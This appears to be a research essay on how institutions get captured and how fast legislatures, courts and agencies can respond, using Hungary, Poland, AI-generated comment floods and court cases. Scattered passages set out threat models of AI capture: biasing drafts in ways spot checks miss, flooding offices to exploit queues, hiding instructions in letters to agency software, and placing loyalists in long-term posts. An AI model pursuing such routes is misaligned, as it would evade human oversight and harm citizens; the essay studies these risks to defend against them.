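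*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) describes how leaders use legal means to entrench their power. They sue critics for libel, prosecute opponents for ordinary crimes, change election laws and let friendly courts uphold these actions. The actions are public but their purpose is hidden, and because healthy democracies also have libel suits and new election laws, someone looking at a single action can't easily tell whether it is part of an effort to entrench power.

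### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts how often countries recover from autocratization, a process in which they become substantially less democratic. It uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, bases on the judgments of several thousand experts. The index runs from 0 to 1. An episode of autocratization starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and the total fall must reach at least 0.10. The episode counts as reversed, or as a "democratic turnaround", if a substantial rise begins within five years of the end of the decline. Nord and colleagues call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election in that time.

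Of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022, 98 (48 percent) became turnarounds. Since the mid-1990s, the share is 70 percent (32 of 46). In a later version with newer data, the two figures are 52 and 73 percent, according to Jezebel's *Study*.

The 70 percent figure leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of them were reversed, the recent share would fall to 32 of 86, or 37 percent. The count also mixes very different events, including military coups and the German occupation of the Netherlands.

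A January 2025 brief from V-Dem comes closer to the question by looking only at declines that began in democracies. Since 1994, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 such cases with a known outcome. Somewhat over half of those 41 later recovered. Successful recoveries came on average about five years after the decline began. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country where democracy broke down returned to its earlier level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years.

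*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that even this is too hopeful. Of 68 cases since 1900 in which a country returned to roughly its earlier democracy score, 36 began and ended undemocratic. Nearly 90 percent of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to stay at their regained level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi managed it, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

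An episode enters these data only if experts recognize that a country has become less democratic, so any capture that nobody noticed would be left out, making the recovery rate look better than it is. The index also measures elections and political freedoms, not who controls each office, so the capture of a single food-safety agency would not change it. V-Dem's brief lists Poland among the democracies that avoided a breakdown, although judges and officials loyal to the previous government could still block its successor.

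### Hungary: sixteen years, then three months

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution. That year it restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on public finances. In 2011 it cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka. It also adopted a new constitution and many more "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. A 2013 amendment barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. In 2021 Fidesz changed several laws so that its preferred candidate could qualify to head the Supreme Court.

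These laws were public, and critics objected to some of them at the time, but hardly any of those critics had the power to block them. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes a disorganized opposition that never came close to challenging Orbán, and loyalists in supposedly independent offices who approved whatever the party wanted.

Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, defeated Orbán and won about 70 percent of the seats, but several of the officials Magyar inherited could have stayed in office after his term ended in 2030.

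| Office held by a Fidesz-era appointee | End of term | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 | Lost the seat under new limits on age and length of term |
| Head of the state audit office | 2034 | Lost a share in the power to veto the budget |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 | Lost a share in the power to veto the budget |
| President of the Supreme Court | 2030 | Judges gain a larger role in choosing the president |
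| Chair of the Fiscal Council | 2029 | Lost a share in the power to veto the budget |

The budget veto was the most dangerous of these powers. One article of the constitution required the three-member Fiscal Council to consent to any budget. Another let the president dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by March 31. Each provision looks like ordinary financial prudence, but Scheppele points out that together they let two officials block the budget and open the way to a new election every spring.

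Magyar's government published an amendment on June 22 that would remove the president, Tamás Sulyok (Serdült, *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány*, 2026). Parliament passed it on July 13 (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Scheppele had expected Sulyok to refer such an amendment to the Constitutional Court, which might have struck it down. Instead he signed it and stepped down, saying he had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). Fidesz had written the 2013 rule against reviewing amendments when it held the two-thirds majority, and that rule now left Fidesz's own appointees with less protection.

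The same amendment removed four of the 15 constitutional judges, abolished the budget veto and shortened the list of subjects that need a two-thirds vote, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research center. In August parliament elected Baka president of the republic, fifteen years after Fidesz had ended his term at the Supreme Court. The vote was 140 to 6, and Fidesz boycotted it (Spike, *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge*, 2026). Baka said that under Orbán "one party captured the state" (The Irish Times, *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president*, 2026).

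The opposition needed sixteen years to win an election, then three months to remove some of the main obstacles. It could move that fast largely because of Hungary's electoral system. Tisza won 70 percent of seats with 54 percent of the vote, almost the same result as Fidesz in 2022 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza could have governed but not amended the constitution, and nearly everyone in the table would have kept their powers.

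It is too early to call this a full recovery. Eleven of the constitutional judges Fidesz chose kept their seats, and the government still planned to write a new constitution. Critics quoted by OSW warn that a later majority could use the same method to remove whomever it likes. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) asks whether Magyar is about to break the rule of law while restoring it. In *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, McCarthy (2026) argues that voters gave Magyar no mandate to weaken barriers that had helped defend Hungary's sovereignty against the EU. By October, Sadurski thought Magyar was fighting fire with fire, and that nobody could yet say whether this would be good for Hungarian democracy.

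### Poland: eight years, and still waiting

The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 and took over much of the judiciary, the prosecution service and the public media. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and dozens of journalists and managers lost their jobs in the following months. PiS also refused to recognize judges the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and put its own in their place. By the end of 2016, a judge sympathetic to the party was running the court.

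None of this was secret either, and resistance had more effect in Poland. Scheppele writes that public opposition often kept PiS from going further. A coalition under Donald Tusk narrowly won the 2023 election and promised to restore the institutions.

Tusk's government then met resistance from PiS allies who were still in office. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the Tribunal obstructed Tusk's attempts to depoliticize the media. When the government passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto and the Tribunal's own authority against them. Winning the next presidential election would have been the simplest way around the veto, but Tusk's side narrowly lost. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, rejected the government's first plans for the judiciary because they would have selectively breached existing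 Polish laws. In July 2026, with an election due the next year, Scheppele saw only modest gains.

Poland's PiS captured less than Hungary's Fidesz did, and in half the time, but its successors have found its changes harder to undo. This is largely because Tusk needs the president's signature, while Magyar has a two-thirds majority and could remove the president. Poland's additional veto player made both the capture and the repair more difficult, as one would expect if slow procedure defends whatever is in place. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's quick repairs may not last. Still, they suggest that an AI could gain lasting influence by getting a few dependable people into nine-year posts in a country where laws are hard to change.

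### Capture without a plot

Orbán and PiS had a goal, and their opponents could identify them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any human or AI trying to take it.

One argument is that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. A government funded by income taxes has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and willing to work. If AI systems did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

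Each step in a gradual capture could look sensible. Suppose a city gives its parking appeals to an AI system, then its building permits, then its budget forecasts. Every change saves money, and residents get faster answers. No single change takes away anyone's vote, so residents have no obvious time to protest. A city that refused these changes might lose businesses to a neighbor that had accepted them.

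Kulveit and colleagues expect that even people who notice their loss of influence might be unable to stop it, because losing influence in one area weakens their defenses in another. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more and more money to spend on changing policy and public opinion. Rapid economic growth could also hide the shift, since people might be richer than ever while making fewer of the decisions that matter.

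Orbán controlled most of Hungary's media and nearly every office, but he still depended on people and could lose an election. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes always relied on human participation, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. They think a state that ran mostly on AI would lack this limit on its power.

The argument is a forecast about much more capable AI, and it may underestimate voters, who would keep their formal powers for most of the process. A city council that has handed building permits to an AI can take them back as long as it still employs someone who understands them. The argument also doesn't quite describe capture, since people could gradually lose influence without any particular AI gaining control. But it does undermine the assumption that a gradual process is safe, because ten years is enough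 time to respond only if people agree that the process is happening.

### Officials who still sign

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) uses a model from imperial China to explain how power could move within a single office without any change in the law. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in the decision. In 1380 a Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in order to rule alone, but there was too much paperwork for one person. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each document, for the emperor to approve in red ink. He could always refuse, but he usually approved the suggested reply.

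Niu thinks one AI system could take over searching the files and selecting a few documents, and another could take over summarizing them and drafting a decision for an official to sign. Approving the draft takes seconds, but checking it means going back to the files and repeating the work the system was supposed to save. An official who wrongly overrides the system will probably be blamed, while one who follows it can blame the software. Officials would therefore hand over their judgment willingly, without anyone needing to deceive them.

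The system's supplier, or an AI with its own aims, could use the drafts to steer decisions without a new statute, vote or appointment, so there would be none of the public steps that exposed Fidesz and PiS.

Niu tested whether governments with more advanced online services had fewer publicly known AI failures, using 80 country-years of data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu took the failures from the AI Incident Database, which is based mostly on news reports, and measured online services with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1. Within a country, a 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident the following year. Niu's explanation is that capable administrations absorb failures internally before the public hears of them.

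The result is weak. It isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a second method that does reach that level uses only six of the countries. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would. The index measures online services, not whether officials let AI draft their decisions, and the database includes failures outside government. Niu also reports that online services made no clear difference to the number of incidents once any had come to light. But that estimate includes all 80 country-years, even those with no incidents, so it can't separate how many failures happen from how many become known.

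Above all, a country may have few recorded failures because few occurred. Niu accepts this and says the data cannot show which explanation is right. A government that fixes its mistakes would leave the same record as one that hides them.

Two scandals show that a capable state can harm people for a long time without much public attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority looked for possible fraud in childcare benefits with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a warning sign. Case officers could in theory review each file, but a family labelled high-risk found it almost impossible to clear its name. Official inquiries eventually exposed what had happened in both countries. Niu chose these cases because they became scandals, so we can't use them to estimate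 how many similar failures remain unknown.

### A record is not the same as understanding

Each person who received a Robodebt notice saw only their own. To recognize that the system was faulty, somebody had to compare many notices and work out how the government had calculated the debts. Publishing documents lets people make such connections but doesn't make it likely that they will. Hungary's two budget provisions, for example, were public, but a reader had to put them together to see the danger.

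AI drafting widens the gap. Suppose an official approves 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official could check at most 24 drafts, or 12 percent, and would have to approve the rest unread. A false statement in a single draft would probably get through. But if the system put false statements in 20 drafts, random checks at that rate would have about a 92 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

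That is fairly reassuring about lies but not about bias. A system that favored one company might recommend leniency whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. A careful reviewer could check any one of those drafts and find it reasonable, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. An ordinary file also doesn't show which documents the system found and left out. Niu proposes logging these documents and the reason for excluding each one, so auditors could see, for example, whether a legal research tool regularly drops rulings that favor one side. The log would help only if someone had the time and independence to study it.

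### What public steps give to opponents

Defenders of slow procedure can reply that opponents don't need to understand everything at once. A public step gives them a text to criticize and a deadline, and even a lost vote can help them find allies. V-Dem's brief credits recoveries to independent courts, fair elections, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest, all of which take time. In Zambia, the ruling party had restricted the opposition for years and looked secure by 2021, but Nord and colleagues describe how a largely underground mobilization against those restrictions helped the opposition win that year's election.

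Forcing an attacker to use formal procedure also makes the damage easier to repair, even where the procedure fails to stop the attack, because the steps are public. Fidesz had written its changes into law, so Magyar's government could see which articles to repeal, which powers each official held, and for how long.

It does less for people facing the kind of control Niu describes. If an AI system had biased an agency's drafts for ten years, a new government could cancel the system's contract in a day. It would then have to work out which of the agency's past decisions were wrong, and might have only the files the system had put together to go on.

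## Whether AI can overload slow procedures or use their delays

The timing test treats an institution's pace as fixed, but an AI might be able to change that pace. If it sent an office far more letters than the staff could read, they would take longer to find and act on the one that mattered.

Many procedures require officials to read everything the public submits. A US agency has to answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, and English planning officers must read and record every objection, even a worthless one, as Longwall explains in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. These duties were manageable because writing took effort, which limited how much people submitted. Officers still have to read every objection, but one service now scans a planning application and drafts objections within minutes for £45, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism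 to jam planning*.

A small increase in letters can cause a large delay. Suppose an office can handle 100 letters a week and receives 90. If the letters arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average turnaround of 1/(100 − 90) weeks, or half a working day. With 10 percent more letters, or 99 a week, the average turnaround is ten times as long, a full week. At 110, the office never catches up, and after a year it has about 520 unanswered letters. Staff can avoid this by spending less time on each letter, but then they are more likely to miss something.

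### Lawsuits without a lawyer

The best data on whether AI is increasing the load come from US federal courts. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined whether more people sued without a lawyer after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The study covered about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions.

Before ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3 percent of cases. Afterwards they did so in 16.9 percent, and by the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share had reached 22.3 percent. The share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, and it began growing by about 3 points a year afterwards. It rose without a clear jump at the release, as one might expect if people gradually took up a new tool. The pattern holds after adjusting for the pandemic, the court district and the type of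 case, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

Cohen-Sasson therefore looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had filed in two categories with especially large increases, civil rights and a mixed group of other statutory cases. The method ranks each complaint on three features of AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints whose average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before 2022, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of earlier complaints that the method flags. Among complaints that people wrote without a court form, this leaves 13.9 percent that look AI-written. A looser cutoff gives 15.4 percent, and a stricter one gives 10.3 percent.

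The three features now appear together more often than their separate growth would explain. All three were strong in 2.1 percent of complaints before ChatGPT's release and 8.3 percent after it. This is more convincing evidence than the close correlation between the flagged share and the number of ChatGPT users, since almost anything that rose steadily over those years would show a similar correlation. The method would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

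The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. Nearly 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Few plaintiffs in either group won, and the difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful. Many recent cases are still pending, so these figures overrepresent cases that ended quickly.

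It is less clear whether this amounts to overload. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 55 percent more cases per quarter than before, but the total number of civil cases rose only 2.9 percent, partly because plaintiffs with lawyers filed slightly fewer. The median wait for a civil trial barely changed between 2022 and 2026. But weak complaints rarely reach trial, so the extra work would fall mainly on whoever screens new cases. Cohen-Sasson did not measure how much time that screening takes.

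The study also gives no sign that anyone was trying to clog the courts. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the other complaints, which suggests that the flagged ones were not the work of a few serial litigants. Filing fees did not prevent the growth either. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent, so most of them were paying.

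### Comments from people who didn't write them

Fake comments on regulations predate chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million in favor of repeal, and a 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million against it.

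The commission voted for repeal seven months after proposing it, which is fast for a regulation. The fake comments don't seem to have slowed it down or changed its mind, since its majority had favored repeal from the start. An agency can deal with a million identical comments by answering one. AI-generated comments could make this harder if each is worded differently and raises a slightly different point.

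In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area, voted seven to five to reject a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters. Staff had worked on the plan for nearly two years. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

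The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message and three knew nothing about it. Those replies are alarming, but they can't show how many of the 20,000 messages were false. It is also unclear what CiviClick used AI for. The consultant behind the campaign says it helped residents voice their concerns.

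People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Board members mentioned costs and strain on the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. In March 2026, 22 elected officials asked prosecutors to investigate this and a second campaign, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

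A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area seems to have aimed for delay. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the letters urged the regulator to do more socioeconomic studies before enforcing the rule. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended waiting a year, though nobody has shown that the letters were the reason. The Council also wants more demanding studies for future rules, which would slow the regulator even without more letters.

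An AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester, Britain, according to Peters's *Drowning in AI tide*, which doesn't say who confirmed the figure. Repeating an objection isn't supposed to help, because planning officers give an issue the same weight whether one person or dozens raise it. But reading the repeated objections takes time, so a campaign with no new arguments can still delay a decision. Longwall describes one Midlands resident who sent over 500 emails, apparently all AI-written, about a single housing application, including a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement.

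Freedom of information requests have grown more modestly. Telford and Wrekin Council received 1,338 in a year, 6 percent more than before, and answered a smaller share on time. Peters quotes several officials who are sure AI is adding to their work, but gives no figures for how much longer their decisions take.

### Checking and limiting submissions

An institution can check whether the people writing to it exist. Westminster City Council received a large number of AI-generated complaints about Heaven, a London nightclub that could have lost its license. According to 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub*, the licensing committee heard evidence about whether the complainants were real and their claims were true, and then discounted the complaints. The council was not deceived, but it had to spend part of a hearing on these checks. A local businessman admitted in April 2026 that he had generated two of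 the emails, and was convicted of making a false statement.

An institution can also make submissions harder to send. In April, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), people must now appeal by post or through a web form that limits length. One official had complained that some appeals were so long that staff risked missing the point. The office says it has no evidence of automated appeals, perhaps because each appeal costs €50.

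Longwall suggests word limits and firm deadlines for planning objections, and wants objectors to declare their use of AI. The Planning Inspectorate already asks people in planning appeals to do this in *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. But limits also keep out honest people. Staff at the Irish office worried about appellants who struggle with web forms, and a tight word limit could stop a careful critic from explaining how two harmless-looking provisions work together.

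### Delay as a tactic

Governments can also exploit slow courts without overloading them. In *The Exploitation of Legal Delay*, Friedman describes a legislature that passes a law it expects the courts to strike down, enforces it until the appeals run out, and then passes a slightly different law with the same effect. Opponents of gun control accuse New Jersey of doing this, and Friedman suggests President Trump's tariffs as an example from the other side of politics. If each law lasts three years in court, five in a row keep the policy in force for 15 years, even if the legislature loses every case. An AI could have the next version ready on the day of the ruling, but the legislature would still have to vote for it.

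Refunds reduce the advantage. In Friedman's example, a company pays a $20 tariff on $100 worth of goods. If everyone is sure that the courts will order a refund, the company also holds a claim worth $20, and the tariff has no effect. If the chance of a refund is only 60 percent, the claim is worth about $12 and the tariff works like an $8 one. A refund doesn't help people who would have bought goods that companies didn't import because of the tariff.

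Agencies also time their rules to suit the politics, and Potter calls it "slow-rolling" when they delay a rule for this reason. Potter thinks such timing may help explain why agencies rarely change a rule during the process, despite constant political scrutiny. A flood of comments would give an agency that wanted to slow-roll a respectable excuse. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the comments had overwhelmed the agency or it had chosen to wait.

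### Three years on a rule about AI evidence

The federal judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI evidence has stalled without AI overloading the process. When an expert witness relies on AI, the judge checks that the method is reliable. That check may not apply if a party submits the AI's output directly, or through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. The committee of judges and lawyers responsible for the evidence rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee has been studying AI for three years.

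The public had six months to comment, until February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received over 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In May the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet and redrafted it for further study. The committee above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A separate rule on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) had been under discussion for six meetings. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

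Seventy comments are easy to read, but the commenters disagreed about how to define AI evidence and whether a human expert must always vouch for it. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A reasonable argument for caution was that an AI might someday be able to demonstrate its own reliability, which would make a rule that always required an expert out of date. Until the committee decides, judges have to apply rules written before this kind of evidence existed. An Ontario committee has drafted rules on both AI evidence and deepfakes, and the text was due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

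### Using AI to read faster

Officials can use AI too. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a recent revision to the US air quality standard for fine particles, in which changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could help agencies process comments and claims on this scale, and help judges, Congress and the public find the assumptions behind a decision in a huge record. That could make government both faster and easier to check, whereas in the past improving one has tended to weaken the other.

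In a British pilot, a tool called PlanAI summarized responses to consultations on local planning policy. Its first trial cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government in England, funded the pilot. Five more planning authorities reported time savings of around 90 percent.

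Those figures cover only one step. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and get usable results. In Greenwich, the tool matched some comments to the wrong policies. Some early summaries did not distinguish issues raised in many responses from those raised in only a few. Officers still had to check the output. The steps that AI can't shorten limit the total time saved, as the fixed days in a legal procedure do.

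Caputo also wants agencies to test and monitor their AI systems in each field of use and keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. Under this proposal, an update that in effect changed a rule would need a new public process, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. These safeguards would take time, though an agency could reuse one audit for many decisions. Carelessness might cause longer delays, since former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

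In *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, Duck (2026) observes that developers, objectors and planning authorities already use AI. If the tools improve equally for everyone, officials may be able to keep up. People in local government disagree about this. Peters quotes a specialist at the London Office of Technology and Innovation who thinks AI agents could keep councils' costs from rising, and the head of a lawyers' group who says that using AI to respond "doesn't necessarily work".

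An agency that receives more letters than its staff can read has to rely on software to decide what they see. A flood of letters could therefore make the agency easier to capture, even if none of the letters persuaded anybody. This would help an attacker only if it could influence the software, for instance by supplying it or by hiding instructions to it in a letter.

### Who gains from a longer queue

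An AI that floods an office also delays its own requests to that office. In the example with 110 letters a week, an application that arrived at the end of the year would wait more than five weeks behind the AI's letters. Overload therefore helps an AI that gains when the institution does nothing, such as one whose owner is already selling a product that the agency is thinking of banning, but it would work against an AI that needed a license from the same staff.

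The AI could try to avoid this by targeting a single application. The Manchester objections all concerned one application, and a company could use the same method against a competitor's project. But if the same few officers handled both companies' applications, the objections would probably delay the company's own application too.

A flood of submissions could help an AI get a decision in two situations. Where the law treats an agency's silence as consent, a request is approved if the queue is so long that the agency doesn't answer in time. A government might also respond to an unmanageable number of comments by shortening or abolishing the comment period. An AI seeking a new rule would then get it sooner, and fewer people would have read the rule before it was adopted.

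## Whether legislatures, courts and agencies can act fast when they must

Legislatures and courts can put one urgent matter ahead of everything else, even when they have a long backlog. In recent years, some have acted within days or even hours.

### Six hours in Seoul

At about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. A military decree banned all activity by the National Assembly, the single-chamber parliament, from 11:00 p.m. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building while staff piled furniture against the doors and members climbed the fence. At about 1:00 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

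The members could move so quickly because the constitution already set out what they needed to do. It requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members, 151 of the 300, demand it. They didn't have to agree that night on whether Yoon had broken the law or what should happen to him.

Those questions took much longer. The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, on its second attempt, and the Constitutional Court removed him on April 4, 2025, four months after the declaration. The wait was less dangerous because impeachment immediately suspended Yoon's powers, so he could not declare martial law again during those months, though the country had to manage with acting presidents.

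Martial law was itself a fast procedure. Much like the Roman dictatorship that Machiavelli admired, it let President Yoon suspend normal politics with a speech, but the constitution also let the Assembly vote to end it. If ending martial law had required an ordinary statute, Yoon could have vetoed the statute.

### A surveillance law in three days

A legislature can also pass a new law quickly, but its members have to agree on a text, and they may not have time to read it properly.

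In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the European rules that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The British government worried that companies would start deleting records the police relied on. After spending three months deciding what to do, it announced an emergency bill on July 10, introduced it on July 14 and had it signed into law on July 17 as the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act. Parliament had three days to consider a law that affected everyone's communications.

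Two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the act in court. A year after it became law, the High Court ruled that part of it was incompatible with EU law and remarked that legislation passed in haste is more prone to error. The government appealed, so the act stayed in force until it expired at the end of 2016. In January 2018, the Court of Appeal confirmed that part of the act had been unlawful.

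Parliament passed the law in three days, and the courts took three and a half years to give a final ruling on it. The main protection against the mistake was the expiry date Parliament had written into the act from the start.

### Urgent orders against the US government

Courts have more practice at acting fast than legislatures, because they can grant interim relief in cases that can't wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions in the First Hundred Days of the Second Trump Administration* (2025) counts 25 cases between January 20 and April 29, 2025, in which a federal judge blocked a government policy for everyone it affected, including people who had not sued. The first, three days into the new presidency, blocked an executive order that would have denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. Another, issued on Saturday, February 8, limited political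 appointees' access to the Treasury's payment systems.

The same researchers had counted 86 such cases in Trump's first term, or about six per hundred days. The rise to 25 reflects how many orders the president signed as well as how willing judges were to block them. The totals also depend on definitions. A Harvard Law Review article found 64 for the first term, partly because it assigned injunctions to the president who made the policy, while the Congressional Research Service assigns them to the president in office when the judge ruled. None of the 25 had been through a full appeal when the count appeared in May, so they are evidence that judges can act quickly, but not that their rulings were correct.

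On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court took away much of this power in *Trump v. CASA*. Six of the nine justices held that federal judges probably have no authority to protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops the benefits of 50,000 people and 20 of them sue. Before the ruling, a judge could order the agency to restart everyone's payments within days. Now the order may cover only the 20, unless the judge cannot help them without helping the others.

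The ruling left other routes open. A judge can still certify a *class*, a group of people in the same position represented by a few plaintiffs, and protect all of its members. Thirteen days after the decision, a judge in New Hampshire did this and blocked the citizenship order again. But a class action adds a step, since the plaintiffs must show that their cases are similar enough, which the government can dispute separately.

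A court order also depends on the government obeying it. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025, since updated) lists 34 cases since January 2025 in which judges raised concerns that the government was not complying with their orders. After Judge Jackson halted mass dismissals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, officials declined to request the bureau's funding. The court found that this violated the injunction too.

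A separate count found noncompliance in at least 740 immigration cases by June 2026. In these cases, detained people had asked judges to review their detention. Just Security doesn't report how many orders the government obeyed, so these numbers don't give a rate of noncompliance. But they show that even a timely court order can fail to stop what it forbids.

The study mainly examines the *presumption of regularity*, under which courts assume that officials have done their duty properly and for honest reasons unless there is clear evidence otherwise. This habit of trust has made judges slower to investigate. The presumption can prevent a plaintiff from demanding documents, and can end a case. Just Security found 90 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them, and by early 2026 several judges had written that the government could no longer expect the old deference. Human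 officials lost this trust because judges noticed their contradictions. An AI that drafted an agency's explanations might contradict itself less often, and would then benefit from the presumption for longer.

Anthropic won an injunction against the Department of Defense in 17 days. The company sued on March 9, 2026, over being labeled a supply chain risk, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favor on March 26. But the department had also applied the label under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that label in an appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. A quick ruling against a government may therefore not stop an action that has a second legal basis.

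### An election annulled in two days

Romania's Constitutional Court acted even faster, and on less evidence. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 23 percent. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later the president released intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok, and on December 6 the court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff, which was due on December 8.

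The documents did not show who ran the campaign or how many votes it changed. Later that month, Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream party had paid for some of the TikTok material that ended up helping Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check it. Georgescu was barred from the new election in May 2025, and many of his supporters concluded that judges had taken the presidency from him.

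The runoff gave the judges a real deadline, though. If they had waited a month for better evidence, annulling the vote would have meant removing Romania's president-elect. The court had to choose between acting on weak evidence and losing the chance to act. An investigation that started when the TikTok campaign did would have given it better evidence by the same date.

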